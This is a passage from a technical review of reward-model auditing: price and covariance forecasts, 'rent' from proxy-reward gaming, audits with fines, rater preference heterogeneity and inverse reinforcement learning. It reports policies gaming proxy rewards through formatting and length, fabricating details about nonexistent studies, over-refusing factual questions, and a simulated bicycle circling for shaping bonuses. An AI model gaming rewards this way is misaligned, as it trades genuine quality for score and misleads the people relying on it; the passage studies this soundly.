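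The price forecast predicted headers more accurately than the covariance forecast did. The covariance forecast was more accurate in total because of length, which has no deletion price. One edited reward model gave less reward for headers, lists and summaries. Because formatted responses tend to be longer, the price forecast predicted that responses would shrink by 0.47 standard deviations, but they grew by 1.28.

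Wang and colleagues attribute this to changes in reward outside the priced features, and a separate measurement supports this explanation. When they deleted one random unformatted sentence, they found that some edits had raised the price of ordinary sentences by up to 0.45 standard deviations. With this change added, the price forecast's explained share rose from 50% to 73%, while the covariance forecast's stayed at 82%. An omitted attribute seems to account for much of the gap, although the extra term also gives the price forecast more freedom to fit the data.

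The interaction between headers and lists had a smaller effect. Early in training, raising the reward for lists made headers less common, by 0.12 standard deviations. This fits with the two being substitutes in the reward, whereas their covariance would suggest that headers should become more common. The effect had faded by step 200.

### Replacing the whole reward model

Developers more often replace a reward model with a better one than change the value it gives a single attribute. Wang and colleagues therefore switched three of the policies to each of three stronger reward models. Two used the Qwen language model, one with 20,000 preference pairs and the other with 80,000. The third used Llama, with 20,000 pairs.

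This time the values of κ came from the earlier runs, so nothing was fitted to the new results. The covariance forecast got all seven consistent directions right and explained 66% of the changes. With new values of κ, it explained 77%, compared with 30% for the price forecast. The result also held under a different training algorithm, the widely used GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread among responses to the same prompt. There the covariance forecast explained 75% of the changes and the price forecast 55%.

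The change in reward from deleting each feature is therefore a weak guide to how behavior will change after a real upgrade to the reward model. An auditor who wants to know what a policy will learn should compute each feature's covariance with Δr, which doesn't require a list of everything the reward model values. But the covariance doesn't show why a feature will spread. If length has a positive covariance with Δr, the new model may be rewarding length itself or something that longer responses contain.

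### Reward without quality

We can know that a policy will use more headers without knowing whether its answers will improve. An earlier study published in October, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), defines the rent of a response as its proxy reward minus its gold reward, both in standard deviations. The policy trains on the proxy reward, and the gold reward is the average score from two stronger reward models. The term comes from economics, where firms seek rent when they profit from a regulator's favor without producing anything of value.

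If training raises the proxy reward by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the gap between them, or rent, grows by 0.8, which is 40% of the proxy gain. In the study's four combinations of policy and reward model, this share was between 41% and 66% after 600 steps. The gold reward mostly leveled off instead of falling, so rent grew without much further damage to quality.

To find the sources of the rent, Wang and colleagues deleted one behavior at a time from the responses and rescored them. Formatting accounted for 35% of the growth in rent when the policy and reward model were both based on Qwen, but at most 4% under a reward model based on Llama. All the rules together accounted for only 6% to 30%. In the Qwen case, this was less than formatting alone because deleting closing summaries had the opposite effect. Length accounted for 14% to 30%, but this estimate is correlational and overlaps with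 formatting.

The rules also missed behaviors that no program can delete. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details at least 97% of the time when asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Those trained against the Llama model did so 17% to 30% of the time, but left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

Interactions make the shares hard to interpret as well. The November study gives the following results for the same 18,537 responses as before.

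| Deleted | Fall in proxy reward | Fall in gold reward | Fall in rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 0.174 | 0.313 | −0.139 |
| List markers | 0.028 | 0.044 | −0.016 |
| Both | 0.485 | 0.216 | 0.269 |

Deleting either kind of formatting alone increases rent, but deleting both reduces it. An auditor would therefore conclude that the policy gains no undeserved reward from formatting if they tested the features separately, but a lot if they tested them together.

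Headers and list markers also interact in the gold reward, but with the opposite sign to the proxy's. Adding list markers raises the gold reward by 0.044 if the response has headers but lowers it by 0.313 − 0.216 = 0.097 if it doesn't. Because the direction changes, no rescaling of these averages can give list markers a single value. The joined lines may be responsible here too, if the gold models score a paragraph higher than a bare list.

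Rent also depends on the gold models being right. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the two that supply the gold reward in both studies. They made correct answers to grade-school math problems more verbose, raising the average length from 171 words to 477. All five models showed a significant length bias, and several of the newer ones penalized verbosity so much that they sometimes scored a wrong answer above a long correct one. Some of the rent that Wang and colleagues associate with length could therefore reflect the gold models' bias against long answers.

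### Audits and fines

Instead of correcting individual prices, developers can check some responses with the gold models during training. In the October study, each response had a probability p of an audit. An unaudited response received its proxy reward, and an audited one received

gold reward − F × (rent above a tolerance),

where F sets the size of the fine. Suppose a response has a proxy reward of 2.0 and a gold reward of 0.8, and the tolerance is 0.7. Its rent is 1.2, which is 0.5 too much. With F at 5 it receives 0.8 − 2.5 = −1.7, and with F at 50 it receives −24.2. If the larger fine is applied a tenth as often, the expected fine is the same.

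The study compared several combinations on the Qwen policy and reward model. Two language models judged how often the policy's answer after training beat its answer before training.

| Condition | Win rate (%) | Share of proxy gain that is rent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 66.6 | 41 |
| Audit 2%, F = 50 | 67.2 | 20 |
| Audit 5%, F = 20 | 70.9 | 21 |
| Audit 20%, F = 5 | 71.4 | 11 |
| Audit 5%, no fine | 68.0 | 37 |
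| Length penalty | 60.4 | 60 |
| Lower of two proxy rewards | 61.4 | 22 |

Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones, perhaps because a few very large penalties dominated the training updates. Frequent audits also put more gold reward into training, which could improve the policy even without penalties. The researchers compared audits with and without penalties only at an audit rate of 5%, where audits alone raised the win rate by 1.4 points and audits with penalties raised it by 4.3. At 20%, the gold reward may account for more of the gain.

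The length penalty cut the average response from 424 tokens to 152 and made the answers worse. Like ArmoRM's verbosity correction, the penalty treats explanation and padding the same.

The table also shows that reducing rent doesn't necessarily improve answers. Auditing 2% of responses halved rent's share of the gain but barely changed the win rate.

### When the forecast of rent reverses

The covariance formula works for any number attached to a response, so it can forecast rent as well as headers. Before the 54 runs, Wang and colleagues calculated the covariance of rent with each change in reward and used it to rank the six edits in the main analysis. The rank correlation with the actual changes in rent was 0.94 over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 by steps 160 to 200.

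A developer who tried each edit for 30 steps and kept the one with the least rent would therefore have chosen badly. The forecasts for headers, lists and length still held at step 200, so the policies were using roughly the predicted amount of formatting and gaining rent in some other way. Repeating the experiment with rewards rescaled to the same spread gave another reversal, as did repeating it with GRPO.

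Wang and colleagues noticed that rent rose most in the policies that had moved furthest from their starting points, especially after a cut in the price of headers. The incentives can change during training. In a later experiment that cut the prices of both headers and lists, they recalculated the covariance for formatting after 400 steps and found that it had doubled under a strong penalty for moving away from the start and changed sign under a weaker one. But when they tested the distance explanation directly, the gold reward didn't fall in step with distance, so the cause of the reversal remains unclear.

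Rent fell under all three replacement reward models, as forecast, and their order was the same at step 200 as at the start. The correct order is weak evidence because three models have only six possible orders, but the directions were also right in all 18 comparisons after the researchers added the other three policies.

They also applied the formula to 13 older modifications, such as audits and length penalties, whose outcomes they already knew. The forecasts had correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 with the ranking by rent, but only 0.28 to 0.51 with the ranking by gold reward. A team that cares about quality should therefore forecast the gold reward directly, but expect that forecast to be less reliable.

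All these experiments used one small policy and features that simple rules can detect and delete. Larger policies may find ways to earn reward that this one couldn't, and most attributes that matter for alignment can't be removed by deleting symbols.

### RATE: attributes that no program can delete

A language model can rewrite a response to make it more positive or less complex, but it tends to change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. To measure the effect of positive sentiment, the method turns a positive response into a negative one, then turns the result positive again. It compares the two rewritten versions and ignores the original. If the language model fixes typos whenever it rewrites, it fixes them in both versions, so the effect of the typos cancels.

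Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that should not affect the reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that it has no effect.

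The proof that RATE works assumes that a rewrite's accidental changes don't depend on its direction, and that their effect on the reward adds to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. Suppose positive sentiment adds 3 points to clean text but only 1 point to text full of typos. RATE will report 3 points for a response full of typos, because it compares two clean versions. So even measuring the value of one attribute this way requires assuming a limited form of additivity.

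RATE can also provide evidence against additivity. It separately estimates the effects of removing an attribute from responses that have it and adding it to responses that don't. If each attribute had a fixed value, the two estimates would be equal, but Reber and colleagues found that they can differ substantially. Results from *RewardExplainer* show a similar asymmetry. For one reward model, its most successful version described behaviors that raised the reward when added in 65% of cases and lowered it when removed in 59%, but did both in only 48%. So in about 17% of cases, adding the behavior raised the reward but removing it from another response didn't lower it. Because *RewardExplainer* rewrites only once, accidental changes may explain some of these cases.

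On several leading reward models, RATE found a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. Policies could still learn to write longer answers, because they learn from whole responses. If the longer responses contain more of the other attributes that raise the reward, length will increase even if it has no effect of its own. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that an attribute's effect on the reward may not translate directly into a policy's behavior, and the 7% result for length shows how large the difference can be.

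Accurately measuring how much a reward model favors an attribute doesn't show whether it is wrong to favor it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE to create pairs of responses that differed in length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, then asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per attribute. The reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time and the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. But their rankings differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of the structure pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five attributes, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

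## Many raters: stated priorities, fitted weights and individual tastes

A reward model gives each response one score, even if the raters whose choices trained it disagree. Suppose headers are worth 1 point to 60% of raters and −1 point to the other 40%. Under Bradley–Terry, the first group prefers the version with headers 73% of the time and the second group 27% of the time, for an overall rate of 54.6%. A reward model trained on all these choices assigns headers a value of 0.19, the reward difference that corresponds to that rate. An auditor would wrongly conclude that raters hardly care about headers.

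The same pooled choices would arise if every rater valued headers at 0.19, since pooling in effect omits the rater's identity as an attribute. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a broad class of standard estimators cannot recover how much a reward gap varies between raters unless the data record who made each choice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that anonymous either-or choices can't distinguish lasting differences in taste from forced choices by people with no strict preference.

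*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when standard preference learning pools raters who disagree, it follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Averaged over raters, A beats 1.2 of the other two responses, B beats 1.4 and C beats 0.4. B therefore gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. If the majority falsely ranked B last, A would win, so raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

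### Directions from anonymous comparisons

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, try to extract several sets of values from comparisons that don't identify the rater. To build their Decomposed Reward Models, they run 550,000 pairs of responses through a frozen network and, for each pair, subtract the hidden state of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction serves as a separate reward head.

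Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 heads on pairs grouped by attribute. With a 2-billion-parameter network, head 9 chose correctly in 96.4% of the humor pairs, compared with 69.0% for a single trained head. It also tied for the best result on user-friendliness, so either label would fit it equally well. These are the best results out of 100 heads, on categories that may contain little more than 80 pairs. The best of 100 heads guessing at random would score about 64% on 80 pairs, so luck can't explain the humor result, but it could explain smaller leads. The researchers didn't examine the heads individually to see what each measures.

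Weighting the 100 heads by how well each did on five example pairs adapted the model to an attribute and raised overall accuracy from 71.4% to 90.0%. But 100 random directions, weighted the same way, reached 84.8%, which is 72% of the gain. With an 8-billion-parameter network, the better of two sets of random directions achieved 36% of the gain. Having many directions to choose from evidently helps, even if they are random.

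Another reason to doubt that the directions represent preferences is that, apart from an initial step that centers the data, they depend only on which responses people compared. PCA uses only the squares and products of the numbers in each difference. If a rater had preferred the other response, all those numbers would change sign, but their squares and products would stay the same. Preferences enter mainly through the five examples that set the weights.

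### A shared basis with personal weights

When a dataset does identify the raters, developers can fit weights for each person. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, adapt a method from recommender systems. Everyone shares a few learned rewards, called a basis, and user u's reward is a weighted average of them:

rᵤ = wᵤ₁R₁ + ... + wᵤₙRₙ

The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. For a new user, the basis stays fixed and only the weights need fitting, so a handful of comparisons may be enough.

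LoRe works well when tastes have this form. Bose and colleagues created artificial users by averaging ten existing reward models with different weights. For the most varied group of users, LoRe predicted 93.8% of choices, compared with 86.4% for a single pooled reward. The advantage was smaller for 40 real people who compared summaries (66.5% versus 63.7%).

The paper also reports 71.0% versus 62.5% on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses. But Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the released code left brackets and quotation marks around only the rejected responses, so a model could pick the right answer without learning any preference. When they fixed this error, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model it started from. Correspondence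 with Bose and colleagues indicated that the error had affected the published figures.

### The rotation problem

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), which builds on this approach, describes each basis reward as scoring a distinct style, such as conciseness or formality. However, even a perfect fit can't show which style each basis reward scores.

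Suppose R₁ scores conciseness and R₂ scores formality. Define a new basis with S₁ = R₁ + R₂ and S₂ = R₂. Then R₁ = S₁ − S₂, so

w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ = w₁S₁ + (w₂ − w₁)S₂.

Ann's original weights are 2 for conciseness and 3 for formality, and Ben's are 3 and 1. In the new basis, Ann's weights are 2 and 1, and Ben's are 3 and −2. Response X originally scores 2 for conciseness and 1 for formality, and response Y scores 0 and 3. In the new basis, X scores 3 and 1, and Y scores 3 and 3.

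| Rater and response | Original basis | New basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, X | 2×2 + 3×1 = 7 | 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 |
| Ann, Y | 2×0 + 3×3 = 9 | 2×3 + 1×3 = 9 |
| Ben, X | 3×2 + 1×1 = 7 | 3×3 − 2×1 = 7 |
| Ben, Y | 3×0 + 1×3 = 3 | 3×3 − 2×3 = 3 |

Both versions assign the same rewards, so they predict the same choices. The second basis reward is formality in both, yet Ben's weight on it is 1 in one version and −2 in the other. An auditor could report that Ben likes or dislikes formality, depending on which version training produced. The −2 is the effect on Ben's reward of adding a point of formality while keeping S₁ fixed, which requires giving up a point of conciseness.

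In general, write the basis scores as a column s and a rater's weights as a row w. For any invertible matrix M,

(wM⁻¹)(Ms) = ws.

Statisticians call this the rotation problem, although M can also stretch and skew the axes. The clothing prices had the same weakness with only one set of weights. Adding raters doesn't help, because the same M works for all of them.

LoRe's rule against negative weights excludes Ben's −2, but more than one basis can still satisfy the rule. Suppose every rater's weight on conciseness is between 0.3 and 0.7, with the rest on formality. A basis of 0.8R₁ + 0.2R₂ and 0.2R₁ + 0.8R₂ then gives the same rewards, with weights between 1/6 and 5/6.

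### What orthogonality and sparsity add

PCA avoids the ambiguity by requiring its directions to be orthogonal (at right angles) and ranking them by how much the data vary along each. If no two directions have the same variance, the answer is unique except for the signs. But suppose conciseness and formality are orthogonal in the hidden state and vary equally, and concise responses tend to be slightly more formal. PCA's two directions are then "concise and formal" and "concise but informal", each an equal mix of the two attributes. This happens however weak the correlation is, and even if each rater cares about only one of the attributes.

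Another option is to choose the axes that leave most weights close to zero. Psychologists have long used one such procedure, Varimax, to interpret test scores. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) explains when it recovers the true axes. If tastes for two attributes are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, a plot of raters' weights is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. If most raters are indifferent to most attributes, the plot has streaks, and Varimax turns the axes to line up with them. A taste has the heavy-tailed distribution that Varimax needs if it is zero for more than five sixths of raters.

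Sparsity, which sparse-autoencoder features also rely on, can thus identify the axes, but only if the tastes are independent. If people who dislike headers usually dislike emojis too, the streak runs between the two attributes, and Varimax finds a single dislike of decoration. We can't tell from the fit whether raters think of it as a single taste.

### Separating shared from personal values

In Reward Basis Decomposition (November 2026), Eldagla and colleagues avoid interpreting the basis. They split each user's weights into a population term, shared by everyone, and a personal term. Multiplying the population term by the basis gives a shared direction in the hidden state, and adding a user's personal term gives that user's own direction. Changing the basis by a matrix M doesn't change these directions, because M cancels. Weights can be negative, so two users can value the same thing in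 opposite ways.

The method was applied to Skywork-Reward's hidden states, using 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset with a median of 225 pairs each. The original Skywork model correctly predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. The new method raised that accuracy by 3.0 percentage points, while LoRe lowered it by 3.2 points because it memorized the training pairs.

The whole gain came from the shared direction. Setting every personal term to zero changed accuracy by 0.07 points, which is within the noise, and the personal terms didn't help even for people with at least 250 pairs. For 60 new users, adding personal weights fitted to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with the shared direction alone. The personal terms didn't reliably improve accuracy on PRISM either.

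"Shared" here means shared within one dataset. The direction learned from PRISM predicted only 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, fewer than the original Skywork model did. The direction may partly reflect PRISM's prompts and responses rather than values that people hold in common.

### What the missing personal gain rules out

A method that finds no personal tastes may be unable to detect them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested theirs on 60 artificial users with known and often opposite tastes. A single shared direction predicted 52.2% of these users' choices, and each user's own fitted direction predicted 91.1%. But the method matched only about half of the users to the right direction, so a person's fitted weights can be wrong even when they predict choices well.

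They also planted a taste in the PRISM data. They removed any existing preference along one direction, then made half of the users favor it and half oppose it. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, which shows that PRISM has enough comparisons per person to reveal such a taste. But even the weakest taste they planted was very strong. It separated the two responses by half the length of a typical difference between hidden states. Because hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, a random direction normally accounts for about 1/64 of that length, so the planted difference was about 32 times larger.

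The results make it unlikely that PRISM contains strong, opposing tastes that are easy to read from Skywork's hidden state. They don't rule out weaker tastes or ones that change with the prompt, so an auditor shouldn't conclude that the raters have the same values.

Other studies do find personal differences. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that rater-specific weights on subjective features improve predictions on Community Alignment, so whether personal weights help may depend on which features they apply to. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to chat with several policies without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, participants rated a policy trained on everyone's earlier preferences 4.33 points above the original. They rated a policy that also had personal weights on a shared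 basis 5.78 points above the original, so pooled training provided about three quarters of the improvement.

### Naming the shared direction

Eldagla and colleagues compared the shared direction with eleven named concepts, such as confidence and repetition. Like Nadaf, they found each concept's direction by averaging differences between hidden states. They used pairs of responses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. They compared the directions by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposites. All the cosines were below 0.08 in absolute value.

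The concept directions depended on which model wrote the texts. When two models wrote texts from identical instructions for six concepts, the cosine between the two directions for each concept averaged 0.67. For repetition it was −0.25, although both sets of texts looked correct. Sampling noise can't explain this, because directions computed from two halves of the same model's texts had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99. A finding that the raters reward or punish repetition could therefore reverse if another model wrote the examples.

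Even the shared direction isn't unique. Fitting it separately to two halves of the users gave directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92 and they predicted choices almost equally well. The data therefore determine the rewards much better than they determine the direction an auditor would try to name.

### What people say and what they reward

One could instead ask raters what they value. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared raters' stated priorities with their ratings of responses in an October study of 1,396 PRISM participants. Before using any chatbot, each participant rated the importance of seven attributes, including factuality, safety and creativity. Together, they then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models, up to four per prompt.

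The researchers measured a text proxy for each of the seven attributes, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. They also measured five features that were not in the survey. Ratings rose by 5.56 points on the 100-point scale for each standard deviation of answer length, the largest effect of any feature. Lists and headings added 1.93 points per standard deviation, and refusal language subtracted 2.14. A baseline model explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding the seven proxies raised this to 22.6%, while adding the other five features instead raised it to 23.1%.

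People's ratings may be consistent with their stated priorities even when the fitted weights suggest otherwise. Participants gave safety an average importance of 80.5 out of 100, but cautionary phrases, the proxy for safety, added only 0.05 points to a rating. These phrases were almost unrelated to how safe participants thought a response was, so their small weight doesn't show that participants cared little about safety. Participants also saw longer answers as more factual, so people who say that facts matter may reward length for that reason.

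Chen and colleagues therefore measured each attribute in three ways and tested whether people who gave it a higher priority also gave it more weight in their ratings.

| Measure of the attribute | Average extra weight |
|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.08 |
| All twelve features, combined to predict perceptions | 0.42 |
| Other participants' view of the model that wrote the response | 0.93 |

Only the first figure is indistinguishable from zero. The last measure describes a whole model, not a single response, and models that people see as strong on one attribute tend to look strong on all of them. General quality can't explain the result, though, because the average fell to −0.06 when the researchers matched each priority with the wrong attribute.

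Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, but participants' priorities among the seven attributes didn't predict this weight. The setting affects what people mention. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) found words about tone in 25.5% of PRISM participants' general statements but in 3.6% of the reasons HelpSteer2's raters gave for particular choices. For safety, the figures were 10.7% and 2.5%.

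People can also give higher ratings for qualities they might not want in the long run. In PRISM-X, ratings rose by 2.25 points for each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale, after Kirk and colleagues accounted for length and three other traits. Fitted weights may describe this preference accurately and still be a poor target for training.

### Real differences, unreliable estimates

Chen and colleagues found stable personal differences in the weights on five of the twelve features. The weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people, in units adjusted for how widely each person's ratings varied. If the weights on length are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal.

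Identifying those people is much harder. Participants had a median of six conversations, and weights estimated from two halves of a person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations in which people really differed by the estimated amount gave similarly low correlations. This is partly because the weights change with the prompt. For example, the weight on length was 1.68 points per standard deviation higher in conversations about controversial topics. Ratings are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identified 44 cases in PRISM where the same person scored an identical response at least 15 points differently on two occasions.

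Personal information added little to predictions of which of two responses a participant would rate higher. A linear model with the same weights for everyone was right 65.8% of the time. Adding people's written comments on other conversations gave the largest gain, 0.13 percentage points. Rosen's second stage relates implicit prices to buyers' incomes and ages, but here adding demographics and chatbot experience lowered accuracy by 0.55 points.

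A better pooled model that used no personal information gained 1.11 points. Training on pairs instead of individual ratings added 0.35, and replacing the linear formula with one that allows curves and interactions added the other 0.76. With so few conversations per person, assuming a linear formula reduced accuracy more than assuming that everyone has the same weights.

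## Rewards implied by a policy's behaviour

The methods so far start from a reward model or from people's ratings. An outside auditor may have only the text the policy writes. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would produce it.

### Weights times features

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example. A driver balances many aims, such as avoiding collisions and staying in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but doubted they could write down the right weight for each aim. They therefore tried to learn from an expert driver, assuming that the reward at each moment is a sum of named features, each multiplied by a fixed weight.

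Under this assumption, a driver's expected reward depends only on the weights and the driver's feature totals. Each total is the expected amount of a feature over the whole drive, with later moments counting for less. A learner whose totals match the expert's earns the same expected reward whatever the weights are, so matching the totals isn't enough to determine the weights.

Suppose a policy can write the four kinds of response from the first example, and always writes the correct one that shows its working. Any two positive weights make this the best response, whether they are 2 and 3 or 100 and 1. Weights of zero also fit this behaviour, because every response then gets zero reward and none is better than the one the policy writes.

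Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call this problem degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. But if no weight can exceed 1 and the rule maximizes the gap between the best response and the next best, it will give both attributes a weight of 1, even if the true weights are 1 and 0.1.

Copying an expert by matching feature totals also relies on the reward being additive. Suppose half of the expert's responses are correct and show working, and the other half do neither, while the learner alternates between responses that only show working and responses that are only correct. Each attribute then appears in half of the responses for both the expert and the learner. But if a response with neither attribute earns 1 point, those with one attribute earn 2 or 3 depending on which it is, and one with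 both earns 6, the expert averages 3.5 points and the learner 2.5. Abbeel and Ng show that this kind of loss is at most proportional to the largest gap between the true reward and the weighted sum of attributes, so a small interaction between attributes does little harm if the goal is only to copy the expert well.

Rawat writes that economists mostly want to recover people's preferences, while reinforcement learning researchers mostly want a policy that performs well. An auditor, like the economists, needs to recover preferences.

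### The reward implied by a log ratio

A policy that always writes the best response reveals only which response is best. One that sometimes writes the others reveals more, because their frequencies depend on their rewards. In the ideal solution described at the start, with penalty strength λ, the trained policy π and the starting model π₀ satisfy

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the response and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

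r(x, y) = λ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + λ log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from a double difference. An auditor who can read the probabilities of both models can therefore test for interactions without a reward model. Not knowing λ affects only the unit of the inferred reward. A reward of zero no longer fits every policy, because training on it would leave the starting model unchanged.

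With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, λ = 1 and a starting model that writes the four responses equally often, the log ratios are −3.686, −2.686, −1.686 and 1.314. Their double difference is 2, the same as that of the rewards, and adding log Z (4.686) to each gives back the four rewards.

The formula gives a reward for almost any pair of models, even when the policy was trained only to imitate examples, without any reward. The result therefore describes how the policy's behaviour changed, and may not match the reward that developers used. Stopping training early also shrinks the estimates. In the formatting experiments described earlier, policies moved only a fifth to a quarter as far as the ideal solution implies, so their log ratios would capture only about that fraction of the changes in reward.

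### A sum over tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) = log ratio of token 1 + log ratio of token 2 + ...

Each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum is exact for every response, but like the sum over layers, it would be exact for any reward.

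Suppose each response in the example has three tokens. The first either shows the working or is a filler word, the second is a right or wrong answer, and the third is always a full stop. The starting model is equally likely to choose either option for each of the first two tokens.

| Response | First token | Second token | Full stop | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.252 | −1.434 | 0 | −3.686 |
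| Shows working only | 0.639 | −3.325 | 0 | −2.686 |
| Correct only | −2.252 | 0.566 | 0 | −1.686 |
| Both | 0.639 | 0.675 | 0 | 1.314 |

The working token scores 2.89 more than the filler word, but showing the working adds 1 point to a wrong answer and 3 points to a right one. The gap matches neither value because the token's score also reflects the answers that are likely to follow it. If the starting model gave the right answer only 1% of the time, the gap would fall to 1.37, although the rewards of the four responses would be the same.

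The interaction appears in the second token. A right answer scores 4 points more than a wrong one after the working, and 2 points more after the filler word. If the answer came first, the interaction would move to the working token, which would score 3 points more than the filler after a right answer and 1 point more after a wrong one. If an auditor highlights the tokens with the largest log ratios, the selection therefore depends on the reward, the order of the words and the starting model's probabilities.

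### Moving reward along a path

Rewards for single steps are ambiguous for a more general reason. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studied "shaping", in which developers add rewards to help an agent learn faster. Klassen's lecture on that paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), gives an example in which a bicycle must pass four places in a row to reach a goal. The bicycle loses 1 point for each step between places and gains 100 for the step from the fourth place to the goal.

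If every step loses 1 point, a developer might add 3 points for each step forward to encourage progress. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so an agent can keep gaining points by going back and forth without ever reaching the goal. This happened in 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards its goal without punishing it for riding away, and it rode in circles.

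The solution is to subtract 3 points for every step back. The table gives the total reward for riding to the goal with different numbers of extra trips back and forth.

| Extra trips | Original | Bonus only | Bonus and matching charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| 1 | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| 10 | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the matching charge, every route to the goal earns 9 points more than it did originally, so the direct route is still the best. In general, a developer can give each state s a potential Φ(s), which is a number, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. The discount factor γ is how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. In the example, γ is 1, the four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal's potential is also 9. Ng and colleagues prove that such additions never change which policies are optimal.

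An auditor who sees the bicycle go straight to the goal can't tell whether it loses 1 point or gains 2 for each step forward.

The same applies to the token scores. Suppose training gives no reward until the full stop, then rewards the whole response. The log ratios in the token table differ from this reward only by shaping, with a potential of 4.686 at the start, 5.325 after the working token, 2.434 after the filler word, and the response's full reward after the answer. For example, the working token's score is 5.325 − 4.686 = 0.639. The policy is the same whether the reward arrives all at once or token by token, so we can't tell from its behaviour which token was rewarded.

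### What more data can settle

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes all the rewards that fit a given policy when the agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for varying its actions. This bonus is equivalent to the penalty above when the starting model gives every action the same probability. The paper proves that, whatever value is assigned to being in each state, exactly one reward fits both those values and the policy.

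Ignoring the full stop, the policy in the token example chooses between two tokens at three points. There are six token rewards but only three independent probabilities, so three numbers remain free. One adds a constant to every response's reward, and the other two move reward between the first and second tokens. If an analyst instead treats each whole response as a single choice, only the constant is free.

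A second environment can remove most of this freedom. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, with λ at 1. Door A's immediate reward is a points higher than door B's, and its reward one step later is D points higher. The log odds of choosing A are a + γD. If γ is 0.9 and the log odds are 2, then a could be 2 and D could be 0, or a could be 0.2 and D could be 2. If the log odds fall to 1.2 in a second environment where γ is 0.5, only the second pair fits.

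Cao and colleagues prove that policies for the same reward under two discount factors, or under two sets of rules for how actions lead to new states, determine that reward up to a constant if the two settings differ in the right way. When the two settings barely differ, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the reward. The theorem is hard to apply to a model writing a single reply, because the immediate effect of choosing a token is always to add it to the text. It could be more useful for an agent that uses tools, since an auditor can change what the tools do.

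*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares which aspects of a reward function different kinds of data leave undetermined, even when the data is unlimited.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A policy with a known kind of randomness | Shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
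| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with equal potentials at every starting state, and steps that never occur |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of episodes | Only steps that are impossible |
| Error-free comparisons of any parts | The scale, and in some environments much more |

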